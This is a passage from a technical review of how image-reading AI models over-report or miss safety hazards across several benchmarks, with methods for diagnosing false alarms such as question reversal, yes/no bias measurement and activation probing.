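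Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had the best macro F1, at 69% each, followed by the open model Qwen3-VL-8B at 63%. GPT-5.4 scored 57%, below Qwen3-VL-8B and two other open models. Two human experts averaged 91% on a sample of 450 cases. Models generally scored highest on the content rules. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety work, scored 84% on those rules but only 36% on the rules about purpose. Its main failing was leaving rules out, but it would still be over-cautious if it missed many excuses. Lu and colleagues' F1 scores can't show whether it did.

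### When the answer key is ambiguous

A list can look wrong because the rules overlap. In the chart test, a logarithmic horizontal axis breaks one rule against logarithmic scales in general and another against logarithmic scales on that axis. If the chart uses bars, the same axis also breaks a third rule, so a model that names only the most specific rule misses two of the three violations.

Something like this seems to have happened to Gemma 3 27B in the companion study. It scored 0.86 on the rule about a logarithmic horizontal axis but 0.33 on the general rule about logarithmic scales. For ordinal scales, which put values in order, it scored 0.70 on the horizontal-axis rule and 0.04 on the general one. The model could clearly recognize these scales, so its low scores mostly reflect a failure to list the general rule along with the specific one.

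Overlap between rules can also make a reasonable list look excessive. For part C of the printing test, GPT-4V named overhangs and horizontal bridges, and one of them counted as wrong. A bridge has nothing beneath its middle, so someone reading the chart could easily think both rules applied.

Merging overlapping rules removes much of this ambiguity, but it also raises scores even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a product listing breaks rules A and B and the model names only A. Once A and B become one rule, the answer is an exact match. Xu and colleagues report much better exact-match scores with their merged rulebook and attribute the gain to clearer categories that help models reason. That may be partly true, but rescoring the answers from the separate rulebooks with the merged categories would show how much of the gain comes from the change in scoring alone.

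A more serious problem arises when annotators record only the main violation. In the GMP benchmark, 980 harmful texts have a total of 1,904 labels, and 81% of the texts have at least two. If the annotators had chosen only one label for each text, a model that gave all 1,904 correct labels would have had a precision of just 51%, because nearly half of its labels would have been counted as false positives. The benchmark includes texts made by combining fragments to create several violations, so the effect would usually be smaller in ordinary material.

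The instructions to annotators and models should also agree. In RuleSafe-VL, annotators activated a rule only if there was direct evidence for it, and left doubtful ones out. In the prompt for models, a rule is activated if the content is "relevant to the conditions described in that rule". An exception for medical images is arguably relevant to any picture of an injury, even when nothing suggests a medical purpose. Models may therefore list some extra rules because they followed the prompt.

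One person's list is a weak standard when the right answer is a matter of judgment. One careful driver might say "slow down" where another says "prepare to brake". In the driving test, one of four undergraduates labeled each scene and two members of the same team reviewed the labels, so there is no measure of how often independent annotators would agree. If a second person independently labeled some of the scenes, scoring those labels against the first person's would show how high an exact-match score anyone could expect.

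Testers can prevent most of these problems by deciding in advance which rules count as the same fault, asking annotators to mark every rule as broken, not broken or debatable, and leaving the debatable ones out of the score. They can also have an expert recheck a sample of the rules that the model listed but the answer key did not, mixed with rules that neither listed, without telling the expert which are which. Xu and colleagues showed their annotators the outputs of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when resolving disagreements, which may have biased the answer key towards three of the models they later tested.

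## Which models over-report and which miss violations

An image-reading model usually reports too many hazards when someone shows it a scene and asks about them, but it usually misses most hazards when it has to explore a home by itself or do another job at the same time. Because the same model can make both errors, it is hard to sort models into cautious and careless ones.

### False alarms in safe kitchens

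The starkest figures come from *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which added six kinds of hazard to simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink or a stove left on. As a robot does a chore, a model receives the robot's camera view, the chore and the robot's steps so far. The model has to describe any safety hazard and answer "yes" or "no". The model answers the same question about moments with no added hazard, including some from 163 chores in unaltered kitchens. In some runs it also receives an accurate text description of the objects in view.

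| | False alarms in safe scenes: image only | With description | Real hazard named: image only | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | 74.2% | 17.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% | 67.6% | 25.2% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1% | 78.1% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.3% | 77.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 90.4% | 86.4% | 34.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.4% | 64.4% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
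| Qwen3-VL 4B | 45.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 69.4% | 56.7% | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.4% | 57.0% | 35.1% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 64.7% | 62.0% | 41.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples) | 94.2% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 92.5% |

Ten of the eleven models reported a hazard in more than half of the safe scenes, whether or not they were given an accurate description of the scene. The description lowered the false-alarm rate for every model but one and helped all of them name real hazards. Errors in perceiving the image therefore explain some of the false alarms, but most remained when the models had the description.

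The table counts any "yes" in a safe scene as a false alarm, but it credits a model for a real hazard only if the model names the right one, so it can't be used to calculate $d'$. Gemma 3 4B reported a hazard in 90% of safe scenes and named the real hazard in only 17% of dangerous ones. It presumably answered "yes" to most of the dangerous scenes too, but for the wrong reason. A yes/no score would count those answers as hits, although anyone acting on them would leave the real hazard in place. GPT-4V's lists in the printing test had the same combination of faults.

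Some of the false alarms were plainly wrong. One model warned that a kettle might fall onto a hot stove, although the stove was off and the robot was nowhere near it. Other false alarms may have been more reasonable, because a "safe" scene here is one with no added hazard, which is not quite the same as one an expert has judged safe. A request to report any hazard also sets no threshold for how serious it has to be.

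### Warehouses and the most frequent answer

The warehouse test by Zhou and colleagues has better-matched safe scenes. They compared 100 surveillance images that contain hazards with hazard-free images from the same cameras at other times. Most models caught more than 60% of the hazards, but their false-alarm rates varied widely. The full test covers 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the group tested in June and July 2026. Most tended to over-report, and only a quarter passed the group's check for balanced errors.

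Zhou and colleagues call commercial models conservative and open models more permissive in their introduction, but in their analysis they place the best commercial models near neutral and the open models across the whole range. They also suggest that weaker models over-report because they are uncertain. The analysis is probably the better guide because it describes the measured scores. Either way, knowing whether a model is commercial or open is not enough to predict whether it will over-report or miss violations.

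The accuracy scores don't settle the question, because a program can do very well by always giving the most frequent answer. These are the scores on the four groups of risk questions:

| | Access control | Fire | Staff safety duties | Equipment compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
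| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Students | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Logistics expert | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On equipment compliance, such as lowering a forklift's forks before driving, GPT-5.5 scored one point higher than it would have by always giving the most frequent answer. The only other model to beat that baseline was LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small 2024 model, which had the best score of all 20 models on both equipment and access control. It also had the worst score on questions about the details of a single object (0.34). It seems much more likely that LLaVA nearly always gave the most frequent answer than that it judges equipment compliance better than GPT-5.5.

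GLM-4.7 has the opposite problem to LLaVA. It scored 0.16 on equipment compliance, far below random choice, so it either gave many unusable answers or favored a less common verdict, which would score at most 0.20 if given every time. If the most common verdict is that nothing is wrong, LLaVA was passing almost everything and GLM-4.7 may have been raising false alarms. If the most common verdict is a violation, LLaVA was reporting violations in almost every case and GLM-4.7 may have been missing them.

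Fire is the only group where strong models clearly beat the constant answer. Most of the kitchen models also did best on fire hazards, perhaps because a flame or a lit burner is easy to see.

### Low precision on building sites

ConstructionSite-10k is a set of about 10,000 photographs of building sites. Annotators marked violations of four rules, which cover protective equipment, harnesses for work at height, guarding of edges, and keeping clear of excavators. In the original tests, every model had high recall but much lower precision, flagging many violations that the annotators had not marked. Graduate students in civil engineering, who received the same images and instructions, had high precision but lower recall.

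This looks like over-reporting by the models, but low precision is weak evidence of it when violations are rare. The roughly 3,000 test photographs contain 323 violations of the rule on protective equipment but only 24 of the excavator rule. Suppose that a model catches 90% of the excavator violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other photographs. It makes about 22 correct reports and 149 false ones, which gives a precision of only 13%, although its false-alarm rate is far lower than that of any model in the kitchen test. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the false-alarm rate:

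$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The examples in the prompts may have made the models more likely to report violations. Some models first saw five worked examples, four of which contained a violation, whereas at most about 15% of the test photographs do. In another setting, the single example was a photograph showing as many broken rules as possible. The examples can't be the whole explanation, because smaller models that saw none over-reported too.

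Prompt length may also matter. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) retested the rule on protective equipment with Molmo, a small open model, using short prompts about that rule alone and a majority vote over several answers. The paper reports that small models can match or beat large commercial ones this way, and credits the short prompts and the focus on one rule at a time. However, the original team had also tried asking about each rule separately, without much improvement. The gain may therefore come from the shorter wording, the voting or the choice of model.

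### Early warnings and severity ratings

A model watching a video can be right about a danger but warn of it too early. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous. The models watched two seconds at a time and answered either "Safe" or the moment at which the danger began. Every video contains a danger, so the closest thing to a false alarm is a warning that comes before the robot shows any sign of heading toward danger.

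| | Warned too early | No warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 5.1% | 87.8% |

Models that warned too early more often generally missed fewer dangers, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds for warning. They also differed somewhat in ability, since InternVL3.5-8B did better than Claude on both measures. Claude's "hazard detection rate" of 94% includes warnings that came too early. Only a quarter of its warnings came between the first sign of danger and the accident.

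The procedure probably inflated the number of early warnings. A model judged a new stretch of video every 1.5 seconds, so it had several chances to raise a false alarm. A model with a 20% chance of a false alarm each time would have a 49% chance of raising at least one in three attempts. The prompt also told models that their mission was to protect the family. And the exact start of a danger is hard to identify. Two annotators' times for the first sign of danger differed by 1.1 seconds on average before the group resolved disagreements.

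Pu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the severity of each danger from 1 to 4. The models, especially the small ones, tended to rate it too high, although some mid-sized models rated it too low. The prompt may be partly responsible. It assigned the top level to any fire or electrical hazard that threatened property, but the annotators' criteria for property damage mention only the cost. In one video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. According to the description, this may cause a fire or explosion, but its official severity is 1. A model that followed the prompt could reasonably answer 4, and the group would count this as an overestimate.

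A model can also rate dangers as too severe while failing to report many of them. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the group's example of a model that overestimates severity, gave no warning before the accident in 88% of the videos.

### Missed hazards when models explore

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with almost the same name, gave the opposite result. It put models in control of a robot in a simulated home. The model could walk, turn, look up or down and report hazards, such as paper beside a lit stove or a knife within a child's reach, and had at most 20 steps. The test has 1,000 tasks with one to five hazards each, for a total of 3,000 hazards. A report counts as correct only if it gives both the right kind of hazard and the right objects. The last column below is recall divided by precision.

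| | Precision | Recall | Reports per real hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 1.03 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9% | 17.8% | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 19.3% | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8% | 14.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2% | 14.2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2% | 11.6% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.7% | 1.4% | 0.06 |
| Human (50 tasks) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 1.00 |

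Every model missed more than two-thirds of the hazards, and seven of the eight made fewer reports than there were hazards. Yao and colleagues conclude that current models systematically under-report, which is a fair description of most of them but not of GPT-5.5. It made slightly more reports than there were hazards, and 70% of its reports were wrong, or about two per task.

Even the models that reported few hazards were often wrong when they reported one. Depending on the model, 41% to 77% of reports were incorrect, so a model's precision can be higher than its recall and still be low. Some of these errors were nearly correct reports that named the wrong object, which counts as both a false report and a missed hazard. Every home in the test contains at least one hazard, so the test can't measure how often a model would report one in a safe home.

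### Being asked about a hazard and having to notice it

GPT-5.5 also helped to build this benchmark. Yao and colleagues gave it ten views of each candidate hazard and a description of what the hazard was supposed to be, then kept only the candidates it judged visible and convincing. It accepted 580 of 3,042, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the descriptions. A person checked 116 of the accepted candidates and found no errors. Yet when GPT-5.5 had to explore by itself, it found only 31% of the hazards in tasks built from accepted candidates.

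The two setups differ both in whether the model is told what to look for and in what it sees, because the ten views were well chosen. When exploring, GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. We can't judge a model's threshold for reporting hazards from hazards it never saw.

The kitchen test provides a cleaner comparison because the model receives the same view when it is asked about hazards and when it chooses the robot's next action. For the second task, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues told each model to deal with any hazard before continuing the chore, and the prompt included an example. Given the text description, Qwen3-VL-32B named the hazard in 76% of scenes with a metal or flammable object in the microwave when asked about hazards, but dealt with it in under 1% when choosing the robot's next action.

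The group then gave the model in charge of the chore the answer another copy had given to the safety question, and its success rate on microwave hazards rose to 71%. Evidently the model had already been able to fix the problem but needed to be told about it. However, its success rate on fire hazards fell from 71% to 44%, and its average over all six kinds of hazard rose only from 20% to 33%.

This is the best evidence that the way a task is put to a model can change whether it over-reports hazards or misses them. When asked directly, the same Qwen model reported hazards in 57% of safe scenes, even with the description. One plausible reason is that a question about hazards implies there is something to find, while a chore directs attention elsewhere. But the tasks also differ in what they demand, because a model can make a false report in one sentence but has to choose exactly the right next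 step to act on a hazard.

There is less evidence that exploration itself makes models miss hazards. When Yao and colleagues restricted models to a single fixed view, GPT-5.5's F1 fell from 30.8% to 23.0% and Seed-2.0-Pro's from 34.7% to 17.8%. Some drop was inevitable because one view can't show every hazard in a room. The published F1 scores don't show whether the models also made more false reports from a fixed view.

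### Model size

It would be convenient if over-reporting were a weakness of small models that larger ones outgrow, but the evidence doesn't support this. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL (with about 4 and 8 billion parameters) appear in three of the tests, and the larger one was readier to report a hazard in all three:

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe kitchen scenes flagged, image only | 45.6% | 69.4% |
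| Robot videos with a warning too early | 10.7% | 47.0% |
| Reports per real hazard when exploring | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The tests didn't all use the same variant of each model, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. Larger models don't always report more. In the kitchens, the 32B version raised slightly fewer false alarms than the 8B version, and all three sizes of Gemma 3 had false-alarm rates between 88% and 92%. With few exceptions, the larger models in each family were better at naming real hazards, but they may be just as likely to report hazards that aren't there.

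### How the safe scenes were chosen

A model's false-alarm rate on one set of safe scenes is a poor guide to its rate on another. Gemma 3 flagged about nine in ten safe kitchen scenes when given only the image, but just over a third of the safe images in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. The two tests also used different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the images.

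A buyer would want a model tested on both ordinary photographs from the site's own cameras, as in the warehouse test, and near misses, with a separate false-alarm rate for each. The ordinary photographs show how often the alarm will go off on a normal day, and the near misses show whether the model understands the rule.

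## Finding the cause of the false alarms

Suppose that a rule requires walls at least 0.8 mm thick and a model rejects a part whose thinnest wall is 0.9 mm. It may have overlooked the wall, misread its thickness, or read the thickness correctly and rejected the part anyway. The verdict is the same in each case, but a clearer drawing would not help in the last one. The main explanations for a false alarm like this can be told apart by testing:

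| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not see the wall | Ask it to describe or point to the wall | It cannot |
| It sees the wall but misjudges the thickness | Ask for the thickness, then state it in the prompt | Its reading is wrong, and stating the thickness ends the false alarm |
| It has the thickness, but a general expectation of failure outweighs it | Vary the thickness | Its suspicion falls as the wall gets thicker, but it rejects even thick walls |
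| It favors the word "no" | Reverse the question | Its verdict on the part changes with the wording |
| It applies a stricter rule than the one given | Ask which limit it applied | It names a limit that is not in the rules |
| Its training taught it to warn | Test the same model before and after that training | False alarms are more common afterwards |

Several of these causes can operate at once. In the kitchen test, for example, poor reading of the image explained only some of the false alarms.

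Models can err in different ways when information is missing. *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for robot-control models, used two image-reading models to judge whether situations were unsafe. Given only the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged every case as unsafe, while Qwen3-VL-32B missed many of the unsafe ones. Both did better when also given the text of the robot's instruction.

### Reversing the question

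Reversing the question, which separates a preference for the word "no" from an expectation of faults, can also measure how strong each one is. Suppose that three models see the same 100 sound parts. In separate chats, the tester asks "Does this part comply?" and "Does this part break a rule?" All three models answer "no" to the first question 80 times, so they look equally over-cautious until the second question:

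| | "No" to "Does it comply?" | "Yes" to "Does it break a rule?" | Average rejection rate | Lean toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects faults | 80 | 80 | 80% | 0 points |
| Favors "no" | 80 | 20 | 50% | 30 points |
| Does both | 80 | 50 | 65% | 15 points |

Averaging the two rejection rates cancels out the model's preference for a word, and half the difference between the rates measures that preference. The model in the middle row has no overall tendency to reject parts, but someone who asked it only the first question would think it far too strict. Someone who tested it on faulty parts with only the second question would think it far too lenient.

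*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the best-known evidence of a preference for "no", shows why this comparison needs care. It tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models answered differently worded questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

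On the 3,394 English questions, the plain yes/no form produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second label ("Void" in this example) than the neutral form. Braun also reports that "no" became more common for four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree?", even though "no" then means the clause is valid. Braun concludes that models favor the word "no" in English whatever it implies. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

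The published counts don't support this conclusion, however. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of "no" answers, which mean "valid", with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. A fairer test compares the two opposite wordings directly:

| | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "No" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
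| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

A model that judged every clause consistently would answer "no" to exactly one of the two questions, so half of its answers overall would be "no". GPT-4o came very close to that rate, and the other four models answered "yes" more often than "no".

The verdicts did change, with all five models choosing the first label (such as "Valid") less often when asked whether they agreed, or whether they disagreed, than when asked the neutral question. GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time under the neutral question, but only 42% when asked whether it agreed and 43% when asked whether it disagreed. Turning a choice between two labels into a yes/no question seems to have made the models more likely to reject the statement, whether rejecting it meant answering "yes" or "no". The neutral question always listed the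 same label first, which may explain part of the difference.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) give better evidence of a preference for "no" in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. The models read up to 105 short moral stories and answered questions with opposite wordings, such as whether an action was wrong and whether it was right. On plain questions, every model leaned toward "no" in every language. On average, the models said "no" about 61% of the time, while a consistent judge would have said it 50% of the time.

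A lean of 11 points can tip doubtful cases but could not produce 60 rejections out of 60. Some models lean much further. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas. When asked both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed the same action, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off answered "no" roughly 95% of the time overall. With reasoning on, this fell to about 60%.

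The preference mattered most in dilemmas where a model had no clear opinion, and disappeared where the model had one. If the same is true of drawings, a preference for "no" could explain much of GPT-4V's behavior in the printing test, because a model that cannot read the drawings has no clear opinion about any part. Picard and colleagues never reversed their question, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

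### Getting the reversal right

"Does it break a rule?" is a better way to reverse "Does it comply?" than "Doesn't it comply?", because the answer to a negative question can be ambiguous. An English speaker who thinks that the part fails could answer "Doesn't it comply?" with either "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues compared the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply with the sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative questions.

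Swapping the order in which the prompt lists the possible answers also helps. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang attributes about a quarter of the apparent preference for "no" to "no" coming after "yes" in the prompt, and the rest to the word itself.

A small difference between the two wordings can result from two larger biases that cancel each other out. Answering "yes" means both using the word and affirming what the question proposes, and a model could be biased toward one and against the other. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no preference when Huang reversed the question, but when the answers were the letters A and B instead of "yes" and "no", it showed a strong tendency to affirm, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This matters little for checking parts, because affirming means accepting the part under one wording and rejecting it under the other, so averaging the rejection rates for the two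 wordings cancels out that tendency too.

Huang also avoided the answer format by letting the models give their decisions in free text. Two other models then read the replies and agreed on 99.3% of them. A tester could do the same with parts, but would also have to check the models that read the replies.

### Image-reading models that favor "yes"

The evidence of a preference for "no" comes from text, and many image-reading models lean the other way. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, answered "yes" 90% to 95% of the time on three sets of paired questions, although "yes" was right for only 42% to 50% of the questions. But on a fourth set, which mostly tests general knowledge of what a picture shows, it answered "yes" 42% of the time, when "yes" was right for half the questions.

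The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "yes" when the answer depends on details blurred in its internal representation. They reduced this bias by changing the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the processing. In the last quarter of the layers, they shifted attention from the material before the image to the image and the question. On one set, the share of "yes" answers fell from 95% to 75%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

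*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that text models also differ in which answer they favor, with some strongly preferring "yes" and others "no". A tester therefore has to measure the preference for each model. Its effect also depends on the question, since a model that favors "yes" will raise false alarms when asked "Is anyone in danger?" and miss violations when asked "Does this comply?"

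### A worker near an excavator

The most thorough investigation of a false alarm's cause is Zhou's study of workers and excavators. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to label construction scenes "HAZARD" or "SAFE" based on whether the visible worker was at risk of being struck because they were in or near the excavator's operating zone.

Zhou worked out in advance what three of the rival explanations predict. If the models fail to detect the worker or the machine, they should mostly miss hazards, because a scene without a worker looks safe. If they detect both but can't locate the worker, moving the worker should make no difference. If they have learned to associate workers and excavators with danger, moving the worker should shift them toward or away from reporting a hazard, but not enough to change the verdict.

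To test this, Zhou needed pairs of images that differed only in the worker's position. Zhou started with 723 photographs from ConstructionSite-10k that contained both a worker and an excavator. Software removed all the workers from each photograph, then pasted one of them back in to make two versions, one with the worker near the excavator and one with the worker far from it, at about the same ground level. The distance between the centers of the worker and the excavator, divided by the excavator's apparent size, was typically about 0.8 in the near versions and 2.2 in the far ones.

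The software produced 500 pairs, which were then checked by hand against seven criteria, including a single, fully visible worker, the same appearance in both images and plausible positions. Only 80 pairs passed. In 315 of the others, the worker was too small to identify, so the software pasted those workers in again at a larger size. This produced 303 pairs, of which 271 passed. Zhou gives the final total as 355, although 80 and 271 add up to 351. Without the check, most of the test would have measured whether the models could spot a tiny figure.

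Qwen flagged 300 of the 355 near scenes and 263 of the 355 far ones (74%). InternVL flagged all 710 scenes. Qwen got both scenes right in only 47 pairs (13%), while random guessing would average 25%. Distance had little effect on Qwen's false alarms. Among the far scenes, it flagged 78% of the quarter where the worker was closest and 66% of the quarter where the worker was most distant.

The models' suspicion did respond to the worker's position, however. Each answer came with a score, the log-odds of "HAZARD" over "SAFE", so any score above zero meant "HAZARD". The near scene had the higher score in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Zhou described the scores with a simple formula:

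$$\text{score} = b + \Delta r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $r$ is 0 for a far scene and 1 for a near one. The *offset* $b$ is the average score of the far scenes, and the *shift* $\Delta$ is the average rise in score when the worker moves close.

| | Offset $b$ | Shift $\Delta$ | Offset ÷ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.03 | 1.03 | 7.8 |

A good checker would have a negative offset, so its score would cross zero as the worker approached. In the average scene with the worker far away, Qwen's odds were already about 2 to 1 in favor of "HAZARD", and moving the worker close raised them to nearly 4 to 1. InternVL's odds started at about 3,000 to 1.

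The offset explains why both models flagged so many scenes, but the models were also poor at telling near scenes from far ones. Anyone with access to the scores could cancel the offset by raising the threshold. Even with the best possible threshold, though, Qwen's balanced accuracy would be only 65%, because its scores for near and far scenes overlap so much.

### Removing the worker

To find out where the offset came from, Zhou also showed the models the same scenes with no worker at all. These are the results, using the models' written answers, which for Qwen flagged slightly more far scenes than its scores did:

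| | Qwen: scenes flagged | Qwen: average score | InternVL: scenes flagged | InternVL: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 76% | 0.69 | 100% | 8.03 |
| Worker near | 85% | 1.31 | 100% | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker close to the excavator. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. Zhou concludes that the models react mostly to the presence of a worker and an excavator together, and much less to the distance between them.

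The ratio alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can be struck in a scene without people, so a good checker should also react strongly when a worker appears. Qwen's error is that its score crosses zero when the worker appears instead of when the worker comes close. InternVL flagged every scene even with no worker present, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to trigger a warning. It also flagged 92% of unedited photographs that showed only an excavator and 52% of those that showed only a worker.

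A preference for the word "HAZARD" may have contributed to the offset. The prompt always listed that answer first, and Zhou didn't try reversing the order of the answers or the question itself. When Zhou blanked out all the words that described the task, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for every image. But this preference can't fully explain Qwen's offset, because Qwen answered "SAFE" for 89% of the scenes without a worker.

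### Information that the answers did not use

A model can contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. To look for such information, Zhou trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. One classifier had to tell near scenes from far ones, and Zhou always tested it on pairs left out of its training data.

| | Area under the ROC curve: model's answer | Internal classifier | Balanced accuracy: model's answer | Internal classifier |
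|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 55% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.63 | 0.91 | 50% | 83% |

For both models, classifiers using the activations distinguished near from far much better than the models' answers did. Other classifiers using Qwen's activations detected workers and excavators almost perfectly. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the classifiers correctly indicated a worker, an excavator and a large distance between them, but Qwen still answered "HAZARD".

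This is good evidence that an expectation outweighed the distance in the edited scenes, but Qwen's answers to direct questions complicate it. Qwen confirmed the excavator in 98% of scenes but the worker in only 62%, and in only 55% of far scenes. So it must have flagged at least about a fifth of the far scenes without being able to confirm that anyone was there. Zhou points out that failing to see a worker should make a scene look safer. That is true of a consistent checker, but the low confirmation rate also suggests that information in the activations is not always available to the model when it answers, so a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

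*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives some support to Zhou's explanation, with evidence from outside construction. It found that expectations from language could override the benefit of visual evidence in five image-reading models. The models' completions tended to be less accurate when those expectations were stronger.

### Unedited photographs

Editing can introduce cues that real scenes lack, so Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. In half of them, the original annotators had marked a worker inside the excavator's operating radius. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. Its scores barely separated the two groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56.

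A test can easily hide this problem. In a separate set of unedited photographs, Qwen flagged only 2% of those with a worker and no excavator, so it would look like a good checker on a benchmark whose safe images were mostly of this kind.

The internal distance classifier did no better than chance on the unedited photographs, scoring 0.52, which limits what the study can establish about real sites. In the edited pairs, Qwen had information about the distance, but its answers did not fully reflect it. In real photographs, Qwen may not have judged the distance properly at all, and that fault would need a different remedy. The classifier may have learned something specific to the edited images, such as where in the frame the software tended to paste the distant worker. Real sites also have several workers, partly hidden figures and varied camera angles.

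Distance may still have had some influence. Qwen flagged 48% of 50 unedited photographs chosen because the worker was very far from the excavator, compared with 89% of the 70 safe scenes above. The two sets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Trying to correct the model

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more hazards. Zhou therefore counted a correction as an improvement only if it cleared more far scenes than changing the threshold alone would have at the same sensitivity.

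The attempts at correction included disabling attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the input to another) or individual neurons, and "steering", which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction as it runs. Before correction, Qwen cleared 22% of far scenes and flagged 86% of near ones. The images were lower-resolution than those in the main test.

| Correction | Change in far scenes cleared | Change in near scenes flagged | Better than moving the threshold? |
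|---|---|---|---|
| Disable eight attention heads | +14.9 | −10.1 | No |
| Disable neurons (101 attempts) | −4.8 to +5.1 | −2.5 to +3.1 | No |
| Steer away from activations typical of false alarms | +0.3 | −0.6 | No |
| Steer only if the distance classifier indicates "far" | +8.2 | −1.4 | Yes |
| The same, twice as strongly | +35.8 | −8.2 | Yes |

Zhou found that disabling the attention heads, which had looked promising, gave the same trade-off as using a different threshold. A later attempt to target heads with a more specific effect made the false alarms slightly worse. The tendency to raise false alarms is probably spread throughout the model, so there may be no single part to remove.

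Only the steering that depended on the distance classifier passed the test. At the stronger setting, Qwen cleared 58% of far scenes and flagged 78% of near ones. A different threshold with the same sensitivity would have cleared only 36% of far scenes. Despite this large gain, the best balanced accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, while the distance classifier alone would have reached 75%. The correction therefore worked because of a separately trained classifier, which failed on unedited photographs. None of the steering changed any of InternVL's answers, because the offset was too large.

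Zhou tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on one hazard in still images. Larger models may use the distance better, and the association may be weaker for other hazards. But it is easy to repeat the part of the study that needs only verdicts with any model, including commercial ones whose activations are inaccessible. For a rule about blocked exits, a tester could photograph an exit with no boxes, with boxes beside it and with boxes in front of it. If most of the increase in reported violations comes when the boxes first appear, the model is mainly reacting to boxes.

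### Rules that nobody stated

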